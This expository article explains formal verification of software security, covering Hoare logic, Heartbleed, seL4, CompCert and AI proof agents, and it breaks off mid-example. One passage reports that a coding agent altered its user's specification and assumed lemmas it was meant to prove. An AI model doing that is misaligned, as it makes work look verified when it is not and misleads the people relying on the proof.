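# Formal verification of software security with AI-generated proofs

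## What it means to prove that a program is secure

Formal verification means using a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property on every input the statement covers. The property can be limited, such as never reading memory outside the program's own buffers, or complete, such as always producing the correct output. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the idea to papers by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. For most of the time since then, few programmers used it because experts had to write the proofs by hand, which could take years for a compiler or a small operating system kernel.

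In 2026, language models took over much of the proof writing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes security proofs that the company's model Claude produced for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind produced over three million lines of machine-checked proof about the messaging app Signal. The value of such proofs depends on exactly what they state and what they assume, and a four-line program is enough to show both.

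A proof needs a precise statement, and "this program is secure" is too vague. People who verify software therefore prove narrower properties, such as "no input makes the program read past the end of a buffer".

### Tests and proofs

Testing usually covers only a tiny fraction of a program's possible inputs. A tester runs the program on a reasonable variety of inputs and, if the results are right, concludes that they will be right for the rest. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, gives the example of a trivial program that adds two 64-bit integers. It has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a 4 GHz processor that took five cycles per input would need about 1.35 × 10²² years to try them all.

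A proof avoids checking every input one by one by representing the inputs as symbols. In the same way, algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² for all numbers a and b without trying any of them. But a program changes its variables as it runs, so a proof about a program must also track what is true at each point in the code.

Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, the paper of 1969, supplied a notation for this. In its modern form it reads

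{P} C {Q}

where C is a piece of program and P and Q are statements about its variables. The whole means: if P holds before C starts, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. P is the *precondition*, which says what C may assume, and Q is the *postcondition*, which says what C must deliver. Together they form a *specification*, the precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. The words "and C finishes" matter. A program that runs for ever satisfies every such triple, so whoever cares about termination has to prove it separately.

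Hoare gave a rule for each construct of a small programming language, and two of these rules matter most. The rule for assignment works backwards. For a condition Q to hold after x := f, the condition obtained by replacing every x in Q with f must hold before it. For example, if i ≤ n is to hold after i := i + 1, then i + 1 ≤ n must hold before.

The rule for loops depends on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at every pass through the loop. Call it I, and let the loop repeat a body S as long as a condition B is true. If {I and B} S {I}, so that one pass preserves I, then

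{I} while B do S {I and not B}

An argument about one pass through a loop therefore covers any number of passes, including zero. This is mathematical induction applied to program text.

### A loop that copies bytes

Suppose a server stores a received message of m bytes in a buffer called src. The sender chose a number n, and the server has to copy n bytes of the message into a fresh buffer, dst, which has room for exactly n bytes and does not overlap src.

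```
i := 0
while i < n do
    dst[i] := src[i]
    i := i + 1
```

The precondition P is 0 ≤ n ≤ m. The postcondition Q is that dst[k] = src[k] for every k from 0 to n − 1. Hoare's paper does not cover arrays, so the example also requires that i lie between 0 and m − 1 whenever the program reads src[i], and between 0 and n − 1 whenever it writes dst[i].

Next comes the invariant, and this is the only step that takes any thought. A good way to find one is to describe the job half done. After some passes the program has copied the first i bytes and no more, so I says:

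0 ≤ i ≤ n, and n ≤ m, and dst[k] = src[k] for every k with 0 ≤ k < i.

Once we have the invariant, the rules turn the program into five purely mathematical claims, which Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, calls verification conditions.

1. *Entry.* If 0 ≤ n ≤ m, then I holds when i = 0. It does: 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n, the precondition gives n ≤ m, and there is no k below 0 to worry about.
2. *Reading.* If I holds and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < m. This follows from i < n ≤ m.
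3. *Writing.* If I holds and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n. This is immediate.
4. *One pass.* If I holds and i < n, then I holds again after the two assignments. For whole numbers, i < n gives i + 1 ≤ n. The bytes below i were right already, and the pass has just made byte i right. The write cannot have spoiled src, because the buffers do not overlap.
5. *Exit.* If I holds and i < n is false, then Q holds. From i ≤ n and i ≥ n it follows that i = n, and the last clause of I becomes Q.

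The loop also terminates, because n − i falls by one on each pass and the loop stops when n − i reaches zero. This completes the proof, which covers every message and every pair of lengths with n ≤ m.

Suppose the programmer had trusted the sender and left n ≤ m out of the precondition. The entry condition would no longer supply that clause, so the invariant would have to drop it too. The second condition would become "if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, then i < m", which is false when m = 4, n = 500 and i = 4. A different invariant would not help, because an invariant must hold in every state the loop reaches, and the loop reaches i = 4 after four passes. The other four conditions would still hold, which is why the faulty program appears to work correctly on input from an honest sender.

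A one-line check before the loop fixes this by discarding the message if n > m. The program then reaches the loop only when n ≤ m, which is the condition the proof of the loop requires, so the whole program is safe whatever length the sender claims.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt their connections, lacked this line for two years. Its "heartbeat" feature lets one computer send another a short text, along with a number giving the text's length, and get the same text back as a sign that the connection is alive. The code did not check that number against the text's actual length. A sender could therefore transmit a few bytes, claim to have sent tens of thousands, and receive whatever was next to the message in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or private keys. In its advisory, the OpenSSL project (2014) attributed the flaw to "a missing bounds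 check" and reported that each request could expose up to 64k of memory. The limit exists because the length is stored in two bytes and so cannot exceed 65,535.

BoringSSL's *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* imports the correction into Google's fork of OpenSSL. A heartbeat record has one byte for the type, two for the text's stated length (payload), the text itself and at least 16 bytes of padding. The new code discards the message if 1 + 2 + payload + 16 exceeds the length of the record. If n is payload and m is the record's length minus 19, the check keeps only messages with n ≤ m.

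Many people were looking for errors of this kind with a variety of tools, and Wheeler explains why they missed this one. Developers mostly write tests with correct input, and a correct heartbeat states its length accurately. Coverage tools report the lines that no test has run, so they cannot report a line that is missing. Most commercial static analysers, which scan source code for suspicious patterns, rely on rules of thumb, and OpenSSL's code was too convoluted for them. A team at Google found the bug by reading the source. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it separately, using a new extension to their tool for *fuzzing*, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs.

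The right kind of testing did catch Heartbleed, but late. A proof attempt would also have caught it, by failing at the second condition, which is false and therefore can't be proved. But someone would have had to be willing to attempt the proof. After Heartbleed, Princeton University's *Security check*, on the work of the computer scientist Andrew Appel, argued that verification could detect such flaws. Appel himself identified expense as the drawback.

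Hoare came to think he had been wrong in 1969 to treat proof and testing as opposing methods, since each supplies evidence that the other lacks. But attackers, he wrote, exploit flaws that no reasonable testing strategy could remove and that only an analysis of the program's text can find. Ordinary use eventually exposes accidental errors, whereas an attacker looking at the copying loop will search for a value of n that nobody has tried.

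### What the proof takes for granted

The five conditions used school arithmetic, in which adding one to a number always gives a larger number. On a computer, a sum can be too big to store. Hoare listed three things a machine might do in that case: give no result, stay at the largest number it can represent, or wrap round to zero. Each behaviour is described by a different axiom, and a proof that relies on one of these axioms holds only for machines that follow it.

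The difference between machine arithmetic and ordinary arithmetic can decide whether a security check works. Suppose the machine computed 1 + 2 + payload + 16 in 16 bits, with wrap-around. If a sender claimed a payload of 65,535 bytes, the true sum would be 65,554, but the machine would get 18. The check rejects records shorter than the computed sum, so it would accept any record of 19 bytes or more, and the bug would return. The real code avoids this by storing payload in a wider variable, which is 32 bits on ordinary machines. A proof that used ordinary arithmetic would have succeeded for both versions.

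Facts like these belong to the *machine model*, the proof's mathematical description of how a language, processor or operating system behaves. The choice of model also determines what must be trusted. A proof about source code applies to the program that runs only if the compiler translates the code faithfully. Proofs about compiled code, such as Anthropic's, do not depend on the compiler, but they do require an accurate model of the processor's instructions.

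The *trusted base* of a security proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to show that the program is secure: the specification, the machine model, the program that checks the proof, and any unproved software and hardware underneath. Hoare wrote in 1969 that someone who had verified the program, the compiler and the circuits could predict the results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

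Mathematics can do less about errors in the specification than about errors in any other part of the base. Hoare wrote that verification "cannot protect against errors in the specification itself". In the copying example, m was the length of the message. If the specification had instead defined m as the size of the memory block that holds the message, which is often larger, all five conditions could still be proved, and the server would still send strangers data left in the block from earlier messages.

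### Two kinds of tool

Nobody verifies large programs on paper, because there are thousands of conditions to prove and most are tedious. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) places the available methods on a spectrum. Fully automatic analyses are at one end, and they handle only certain properties of certain programs. Proof assistants are at the other end. They can handle any property that can be stated mathematically, but the user has to write the proofs. Automated verifiers are in between, and most verification of real code uses either these or proof assistants.

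An *automated verifier*, such as Dafny, Verus or SPARK's GNATprove, turns annotated code into verification conditions and passes them to a solver, which looks for counterexamples. For the second condition above, the solver would search for whole numbers with 0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ m and i < n but i ≥ m, and establish that there are none. Without the clause n ≤ m, it would find some immediately.

The user has to supply the specification and, often, the invariants. The website of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, has an example program that computes the whole-number square root of N. The program starts with r = 0 and adds one to r as long as (r + 1)² ≤ N. The postcondition is r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². The program and specification are both correct, but Dafny still rejects them. The solver can derive N < (r + 1)² because the loop condition is false when the loop ends, but it cannot derive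 r² ≤ N. The proof succeeds once the user adds the line "invariant r\*r <= N".

How often people have to intervene varies. The same page describes an experiment in which researchers removed every such hint from 326 Dafny programs, and the solver still verified all but 83. Rejections are the awkward part of the method because the user has to work out whether the program is wrong, the specification is wrong or a hint is missing.

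A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, is a program in which people write both statements and proofs. The user supplies the specification, the invariants, the intermediate lemmas and the argument itself, though small procedures can fill in the routine steps. The proof also needs a model of the machine in the same language, which someone must write if it doesn't already exist. This work takes rare skills, and Kleppmann (2025) guesses in *Prediction* that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs for software.

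In return, the user has to trust less software. A proof assistant has at its core a *proof checker*, a small program that accepts or rejects each finished proof. The user needs to trust the checker but not the software that produced the proof, however complex it is. With an automated verifier, the user normally also has to trust the solver and the software that translates the program into conditions, both of which are large.

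### Finding a proof and checking one

The conditions for the copying loop were easy to prove, but no computer can take any program at all and report whether it is safe. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose there were such a procedure, H. Then someone could write a new program that reads the text of a program and uses H to learn whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. The new program runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When the new program receives its own text, H is wrong whichever answer it returns, because the program does the opposite.

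In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result to every property of what programs compute, except the trivial ones that all programs have or none have. By *Rice's theorem*, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has a given nontrivial property of this kind. Reading outside a buffer is strictly a matter of how a program runs rather than what it computes, but the same argument applies. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program ever makes such a read. Given any program A and an input, we could build a new program that first simulates A on that input, without reading outside any buffer, and then reads one byte past the end of a buffer. The new program makes a bad read exactly if A stops, so the tool would solve Turing's problem, which no algorithm can do.

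A real computer has finite memory, so in theory one could check all its states, but there are far more of them than Wheeler's 2¹²⁸. In practice, every automatic tool involves a trade-off. Some raise false alarms, others miss bugs, and automated verifiers sometimes fail without hints.

Rice's theorem is about all programs at once, though, and doesn't rule out a proof for a particular one. The copying loop has a proof, and anyone can check it. Hoare's paper contains a slightly longer proof, for a program that divides by repeated subtraction. Each of its twelve lines is justified by an axiom, a lemma, or a rule applied to one or two earlier lines. Checking the proof means comparing each line with a pattern. A clerk could do that without knowing what division is, and so can a small program. The checking always ends, because the proof is finite and already includes the invariant, which is the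 hard part.

Finding a proof is harder than checking one. A machine could in principle generate every possible text in order of length and run the checker on each. This search would eventually find a proof if one exists, but it would take far too long for any property of interest, and it would never end if there were no proof. Even a true property may have no proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts that Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In practice, finding a proof therefore requires guessing, especially about invariants and lemmas, and for decades specialists made those guesses.

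This is why an unreliable AI can be a useful prover. If a language model reads some code and reports no buffer errors, the report is only as reliable as the model, and somebody has to check the code again. The model's track record hardly matters if it produces a proof instead. Kleppmann writes of language models that "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A valid proof found after nine hundred failures is as good as one an expert writes on the first attempt, though the cost may differ. The error messages also show where an attempt failed, which can help the model with the next one. A *proof agent* is a language model running in such a loop.

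A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement it is given, not that the statement is still the one the user cared about. Spiwack had a coding agent write a small logic solver in Rocq and prove it correct, and he caught the agent altering his specification and assuming lemmas that it was supposed to prove. He now advises keeping the few statements that matter separate from the thousands of lines of proof, so that a person will notice if one of them changes.

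## What experts had verified by hand, and what it cost

Before language models wrote proofs, specialists had written them by hand for a few complete systems. The two best known are seL4, an operating system kernel, and CompCert, a C compiler.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so one bug in it can compromise everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel designed at the research centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales in Sydney. It is small because it leaves device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs. It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code when the team finished its first proof, which the seL4 Foundation dates to 29 July 2009.

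*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the seL4 kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification sets out what each operation does, the executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third level is the C code. For example, the scheduler decides which thread runs next. In the abstract specification, it picks any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues in order of priority, and the C code implements that search with arrays and pointers.

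The proof connects these levels by *refinement*. A detailed version refines an abstract one if the abstract version permits everything the detailed one can do. To prove this, the team defined a relation between the states of the two versions. They showed that whenever two states are related and the detailed version takes a step, the abstract version has a matching step that leads to a related state. By induction, the two stay matched for as long as the kernel runs. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

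User programs in the model can do anything to the memory they have access to, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. The kernel therefore never crashes or loops forever, and no argument a program passes to it can cause a buffer overflow.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, GCC, was correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains how the project later removed that assumption without verifying GCC itself. A tool translates each C function and its compiled counterpart into a common notation, and automatic solvers then prove that the two behave alike. This worked for all the functions in the original proof when GCC optimised lightly, and for 214 of 266 functions at the heavier setting that the kernel normally uses. The lighter setting typically made system calls 15 to 25% slower.

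Users of this result have to trust the comparison tool and its two solvers, which is still far less to trust than all of GCC. The start-up code and hand-written assembly remained unproved. The proofs now cover Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors, but the seL4 Foundation warns in *seL4 Proofs* that not every property has been proved for every configuration.

### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel can follow its specification exactly and still be insecure if the specification lets one program interfere with another. The team therefore proved further theorems about the abstract specification. In seL4, a program can act on an object only if it holds a *capability*, an unforgeable token that grants a particular right. A policy sorts programs and objects into labelled groups and lists the rights each group has over the others.

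The integrity theorem starts from a state s in which nobody holds more rights than the policy p allows. If the kernel then takes one step on behalf of a program, the resulting state s′ differs from s only where p entitles that program to make changes. A companion theorem, authority confinement, shows that nobody holds excess rights in s′ either, so the integrity theorem also applies to the next step and every step after it. The policy has to be sensible. For example, the integrity theorem does not apply if p lets an untrusted program pass its rights to another group.

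Confidentiality is harder to state because reading a secret doesn't change it. The definition compares two runs whose starting states look the same to an observing group. If the running group is allowed to send the observer information, the starting states must also look the same to the running group. They can differ in any other way. After one step of each run, the resulting states must still look the same to the observer. This is a form of *noninterference*, the property that secret data has no effect on what an observer can see.

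Refinement carries integrity from the specification down to the code, but it does not automatically do the same for confidentiality. Suppose the specification allows a public variable v1 to become either 0 or 1, and the code reads

```
if (v2) v1 = 0; else v1 = 1;
```

where v2 is another program's secret. The code obeys the specification and leaks the secret. To rule this out, the team had to remove every such visible choice from the specification. They also changed the scheduler so that it moves between groups on a fixed rota, since a choice that depended on one group's activity would have told the others about it. The theorem does not cover what a program can learn from timing.

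### The CompCert compiler

The seL4 team checked the compiled code of one program. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at the French institute Inria instead proved a theorem about the compiler that covers every program it accepts. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, published in 2009, states it as follows:

for all S, C and B ∉ Wrong, if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B

S is a source program, C is the code the compiler produces from it, and S ⇓ B means S runs with observable behaviour B. The behaviour includes whether the program stops and what input and output it performs. *Wrong* is the set of behaviours in which a program does something undefined, such as reading outside an array. The formula means that if the compiler accepts a program that does not go wrong, the compiled code behaves as the source does.

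The theorem guarantees nothing about a run in which the source program goes wrong, so it cannot make up for a missing bounds check. It also does not guarantee that compilation succeeds, since, as Leroy points out, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem.

CompCert translates a program in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof, and if every pass preserves behaviour then so does the whole sequence. For a difficult pass, the team could leave the translation unproved and instead verify a *validator*, a program that checks each result and rejects any it cannot confirm. This is useful when the validator is simpler than the translation. Proof agents later used the same approach, with a reliable checker testing the output of an unreliable producer.

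In 2009, the unproved parts of CompCert included the parser, which reads the text of the C program, and the assembler and linker, which produce the final file. The project added a verified parser in 2014 and a verified type checker in 2015.

### Cryptographic code and SPARK

Cryptographic routines suit verification well because they are short, they seldom change once a standards body has settled the algorithm, and the published standard is already close to a specification. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) lists among the field's breakthroughs a proof of OpenSSL's code for HMAC, a method of detecting altered messages. Appel and three colleagues published the proof in 2015, the year after OpenSSL's Heartbleed bug was disclosed.

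Project Everest, which Microsoft Research, Inria and Carnegie Mellon University began in 2016, produced a library of such routines called HACL\*. Its proofs show that the code is memory-safe and computes correct results, and that secrets do not influence which branches it takes or which addresses it reads. Mozilla put HACL\* code into the Firefox browser in 2017, and Python adopted it for hashing in version 3.12. Microsoft also uses an Everest tool called EverParse in its Hyper-V virtualisation software. EverParse generates verified code that checks the lengths and fields of incoming messages, the kind of check that OpenSSL's heartbeat lacked.

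Amazon's cryptographic library, AWS-LC, includes arithmetic routines with proofs about the machine code itself. For another of its libraries, s2n, Amazon and the company Galois set up proofs that rerun automatically whenever the code changes.

Users of SPARK, a subset of the Ada language with the automated verifier GNATprove, can save effort by proving a weaker property. They often prove only that a program has no run-time errors, such as overflows or out-of-range array indexes, and leave most of the work to the solver. Britain's air traffic service, NATS, uses SPARK in a system that helps controllers foresee conflicts between aircraft. The chip maker NVIDIA uses it for security-critical firmware.

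### What the proofs cost

Klein and colleagues published a breakdown of the work on seL4 in 2014:

| Part of the work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the two formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
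| Comparing the C code with the compiled code | 2 |
| Integrity | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality | 3.4 |

The often-cited 20 person-years covers the tools, the specifications and the two refinement proofs. Almost half of it went into tools that other projects could reuse. The security theorems took comparatively little effort because the team could prove them about the abstract specification. About half the effort on confidentiality went into the scheduler, the removal of visible choices and the repairs that followed.

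Published figures for the length of the proof differ because they count different things. In their 2009 paper, Klein and colleagues list 110,000 lines for the first refinement and 55,000 for the second. Their total of 200,000 also includes the framework, the libraries and some tool-generated proofs, although Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* describes all 200,000 lines as manually written. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "over 100K lines" without defining the count. That figure could refer to the first refinement alone, or it may be a loose lower bound. By 2017 the proofs had passed 600,000 lines, as the team added security theorems, features and hardware.

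Kleppmann estimates that each line of C took half a person-day of work and 23 lines of proof, dividing 200,000 lines of proof by 8,700 lines of C. The 8,700 lines include 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof doesn't cover, so the ratio for the 7,500 verified lines is closer to 27 lines of proof per line of C.

In 2014 the team estimated that repeating the work, with a similar kernel and a similar proof, would take 8 person-years, twice what a standard estimating tool predicted for the code without any proof. In 2017 Klein and colleagues gave a factor of five over ordinary programming, which is roughly what the first attempt took. Even that was cheaper than traditional certification. The kernel and its correctness proof cost $362 per line, against an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating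 secure products.

AbsInt, the company that sells the CompCert compiler, reports that CompCert took 100,000 lines of Rocq and six person-years. Estimates of the proof's length range from about five to about eight times that of the compiler itself.

### Where the labour went

Invariants took 80% of the effort in seL4's first refinement. Only one short loop body had to preserve the copying loop's invariant, but every operation in the kernel has to preserve each kernel invariant. For example, if the scheduler keeps its threads in a linked list, someone must prove that no other function damages the list, even one unrelated to scheduling. The team proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depended on one another.

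One group of invariants justifies a shortcut in how the kernel reuses memory. Before the kernel reuses a block, nothing in the system may still refer to an object there. Searching all of memory would be slow, so the kernel uses a single comparison to check whether the block's capability has any descendants in a tree that records how capabilities arose. This check is sound because every object in use has a capability somewhere, and any capability for an object inside the block must descend from the block's own. If there are no descendants, the block contains no objects in use. A further invariant, that references can be traced in both directions, rules out stray pointers. The check is safe only if all these invariants hold after every kernel operation.

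The invariants rest on supporting lemmas. He et al. put the number of theorems and lemmas in seL4 at around 20,000, and AI can now prove many of them. A typical lemma is that swapping two valid capabilities leaves no dangling pointers. Its proof has three steps, but the person writing it must know which of the project's own lemmas and proof procedures to apply.

Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Many were typing errors or missed updates, and some could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

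A finished proof needs updating whenever the code changes, and the effort depends little on the size of the change. The team needed two or three days to verify a small optimisation that took a day to write. But when they added single-use capabilities for replying to messages, which changed less than 5% of the code, repairing the proof took about a person-year. Previously, capabilities could be created and deleted only under tight restrictions, and the new feature broke invariants that relied on those restrictions.

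### Small, stable and critical components

Proof effort also seems to rise faster than the size of the problem. In six projects, four of them parts of seL4, Klein and colleagues found that proof length grew with the square of the statement's size, measured by the number of definitions it involves. Doubling the statement's size would quadruple the length of the proof. A later study of a large archive of Isabelle proofs found this pattern in only about 50 of 200 entries, but software proofs were prominent among the entries that fit it.

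These costs explain why specialists chose small components that rarely change. Kleppmann adds that for most software, bugs are expected to cost less than a proof, and users bear much of the cost of bugs anyway. Verification was therefore worth the expense mainly where a failure could be disastrous or where one small component protected much other software.

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an experimental helicopter, was an example of the second case. Its mission computer ran both critical software and an unverified copy of Linux on top of seL4. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, professional attackers received full control of the Linux system but could not break out of it to affect the rest of the computer. The same team had succeeded against earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. The result suggests that the kernel's isolation worked in a realistic setting,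 though, as Klein and colleagues note, it does not prove the system secure.

In safety-critical industries, a verified compiler can replace part of the certification work. Kästner, Wünsche and colleagues describe in *CompCert* (2018) the use of the CompCert compiler in an application certified under IEC 60880, a standard for software in nuclear power plants. In early 2026 CompCert qualified for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 airliners. According to Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), this was the first time developers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for using a compiler. Such credit lets them reduce or automate some of the required checks on compiled code.

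Companies such as Kry10 also build products on seL4. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Kry10's Martin Dehnel-Wild describes systems for government customers and argues that formal methods are ready for use outside the laboratory. He blames the remaining obstacles largely on the field itself, which he says has promised too much, built tools that are painful to use, and neglected customers whose systems keep changing.

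## The security properties that can be stated and proved

The seL4 team proved correctness, integrity and confidentiality as separate theorems because a kernel can have one of these properties and lack another. The properties below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, but a later property does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, a program can compute every result correctly and still leak a secret, or it can keep every secret but never return a result.

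*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a common way to state security properties. A *trace* is the sequence of states in one run of a program, and T is the set of all traces the program can produce. Many properties can be written as a set P of acceptable traces. A program has such a property if T ⊆ P, so we can judge each run on its own.

A *safety property* forbids a bad event that can be observed after finitely many steps and that nothing later can undo. It is usually proved with an invariant. A *liveness property* requires something good to happen eventually. Proving it requires a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, such as n − i in the copying loop.

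### Memory safety and freedom from crashes

*Memory safety* means a program reads and writes only memory it is allowed to use. Whenever the program accesses position i of a buffer of length n, the buffer must still be allocated and 0 ≤ i < n must hold. This rules out Heartbleed and overflows that let an attacker overwrite neighbouring data.

Freedom from crashes is a slightly stronger property than memory safety. A Rust program, for example, normally stops with a "panic" when an array index is out of range. The panic protects the memory, but an attacker who can trigger it can shut down a server. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves that Microsoft's cryptographic code never panics.

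These proofs take comparatively little work because nobody has to describe what the program is for. The language determines the conditions to prove, such as one for each array access, and the user supplies invariants that help show the indexes stay in range. The proofs can still rule out many vulnerabilities. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors. Microsoft and Google have reported similar shares for their own C and C++ code, though the share is probably lower for software in other languages. The AI-written proofs for existing open-source libraries focus on crashes caused by such errors.

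A program without run-time errors can still do the wrong thing. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, including an implementation of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. GNATprove confirmed that the SSH code had no run-time errors. But the agent had swapped two inputs to the hash that produces the session keys, so the first encrypted packet failed when the program connected to OpenSSH.

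### Functional correctness

A program is functionally correct if its output is exactly what its specification prescribes. If the specification defines the right answer for input x as f(x), the statement to prove is

{P(x)} C {result = f(x)}

for every x. Ho and colleagues give a small example based on ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM often needs the remainder of a number after division by 3329. Their function finds it without dividing:

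```
quotient := (x * 1290168) >> 32
x := x - quotient * 3329
```

The operation ">> 32" divides by 2³² and drops the fraction. Since 1290168 is 2³²/3329 rounded up, the first line estimates how many times 3329 goes into x. The theorem is that if x < 2 × 3329, the function finishes without a panic and leaves x mod 3329.

Lean reduces this to three facts, which it proves automatically: the second multiplication does not overflow, the subtraction does not go below zero, and the result is the remainder. We can check the last one by hand. The quotient is 0 for every x up to 3328, because 3328 × 1290168 is just below 2³². It is 1 for every x from 3329 to 6657, because the product then lies between 2³² and 2 × 2³².

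For a full algorithm, someone also has to write f. Ho and colleagues transcribed the published standards into Lean, line by line where possible, so reviewers could compare the two. The invariants also have to describe how much of the answer the program has computed so far. This extra work explains the uneven coverage in Philipp's collection. His agents proved functional correctness for standard hash functions, the AES cipher and a key-exchange function, all of which had mathematics simple enough to model. For the post-quantum schemes, they proved only that the code has no run-time errors.

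### Access control

Under access control, every operation stays within the rights of whoever requested it. Clarkson and Schneider's formula amounts to

for every step i: rights needed for step i ⊆ rights the requester held in state i − 1

The formula uses the state before the operation because otherwise an operation could grant itself the right it needed. The formula states a safety property, so an invariant can establish it. The proof also needs a policy, a record of who owns each object, and an argument that rights cannot spread beyond what the policy allows. seL4's integrity theorem is of this type.

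Access control does not limit what a program can deduce from operations it is allowed to perform. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears, so a program that deletes its own capability might be able to detect whether another group still holds one. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, discovered this channel while proving confidentiality. They closed it by requiring a spare copy of every capability that crosses between groups, stored where no program can reach it, so that no program can delete the last one.

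### Noninterference

To rule out such deductions, a property has to compare runs. Write s ~ t if the states s and t look the same to an observer, and C(s) for the state in which program C finishes when it starts in s. For a program that always finishes and makes no random choices, *noninterference* is the statement

for all s and t: if s ~ t, then C(s) ~ C(t)

The two starting states may contain different secrets. If the results still look the same, the observer learns nothing about those secrets. The code in the seL4 example violates the formula because it set the public variable v1 according to the secret v2. Two starting states with v2 = 0 and v2 = 1 can look the same to the observer, but the results differ in v1.

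In this strict form, noninterference would forbid every login program, because the response to a guess depends on the stored password. A practical policy has to permit some disclosure. *Assuming You Knew* (Naumann, 2026) does this by adding conditions to the premise. For a login, the two runs must agree on the number of guesses made and, while that number is below ten, on whether the guess matches the password. The observer may then learn only whether a guess was right. Naumann points out that even this discloses too much if there are few possible passwords.

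### Why two runs are harder than one

A tester cannot detect a violation of noninterference by watching one run, because the violation is a difference between runs with different secrets. A run that prints 7 leaks information if another secret would have produced 8, but is harmless if the program would have printed 7 whatever the secret was. For the same reason, an ordinary invariant about one run does not directly rule out a violation.

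A technique called *self-composition* turns noninterference into a property of single runs. It combines a program P with a copy P′ in which every variable has a new name, so that x becomes x′. Noninterference for P then means that if all public variables equal their copies at the start of the combined program P; P′, they also equal them at the end.

Clarkson and Schneider generalised this from two runs to any fixed number k. For example, a system might split a secret into k shares and be required never to output all of them across its runs. Exposing a violation could take k runs, so the proof combines k copies of the system. This method does not cover properties for which no fixed number of runs is always enough to expose a violation.

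The combined program is harder to verify than the original. If P has 1,000 possible paths, two runs can pair them in a million ways. Different secrets might also make one run go through a loop twice and the other five times, so there may be no obvious points at which to compare them. If P finishes before P′ starts, the proof has to describe P's result in enough detail to compare it later, which can come close to proving functional correctness. Running the copies side by side allows simpler invariants, such as x = x′, but only if someone finds a way to line up their steps.

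Even specialists make mistakes in these arguments. Naumann co-wrote a 2018 paper that gave a method for proving security over many runs by reasoning about individual steps. The published proof had a significant flaw, which the authors announced when they presented the paper. In 2026 Naumann used the coding agent Claude Code to develop a corrected proof in Rocq. The machine check confirmed that the announced correction was basically right but revealed errors in the details.

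### Constant-time execution

Noninterference protects secrets only from the observations it includes. An attacker who can time a program sees more than its output. *Constant-time execution* adds to the observer's view the branches that the program takes and the memory addresses that it uses. Stricter versions add the operands of instructions such as division, whose duration can depend on the numbers involved. If leak(C, s) is the record of all this for a run from state s, the property is

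for all s and t: if s ~ t, then leak(C, s) = leak(C, t)

Despite the name, the running time may depend on public data, such as the length of a message.

Here is a program that compares a guess with a stored password, where both have n characters:

```
i := 0
while i < n and guess[i] = pass[i] do
    i := i + 1
return (i = n)
```

The specification is that the program returns true exactly when the two strings are equal. We can use the loop invariant that 0 ≤ i ≤ n and guess[k] = pass[k] for every k < i. When the loop stops, either i = n, so all characters match, or guess[i] differs from pass[i], so the strings are unequal. The program is therefore functionally correct. It also satisfies the relaxed login policy, as long as the observer sees only the answer.

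Now let the attacker guess "mist" in two runs with different passwords:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Guess (public) | mist | mist |
| Password (secret) | lamp | milk |
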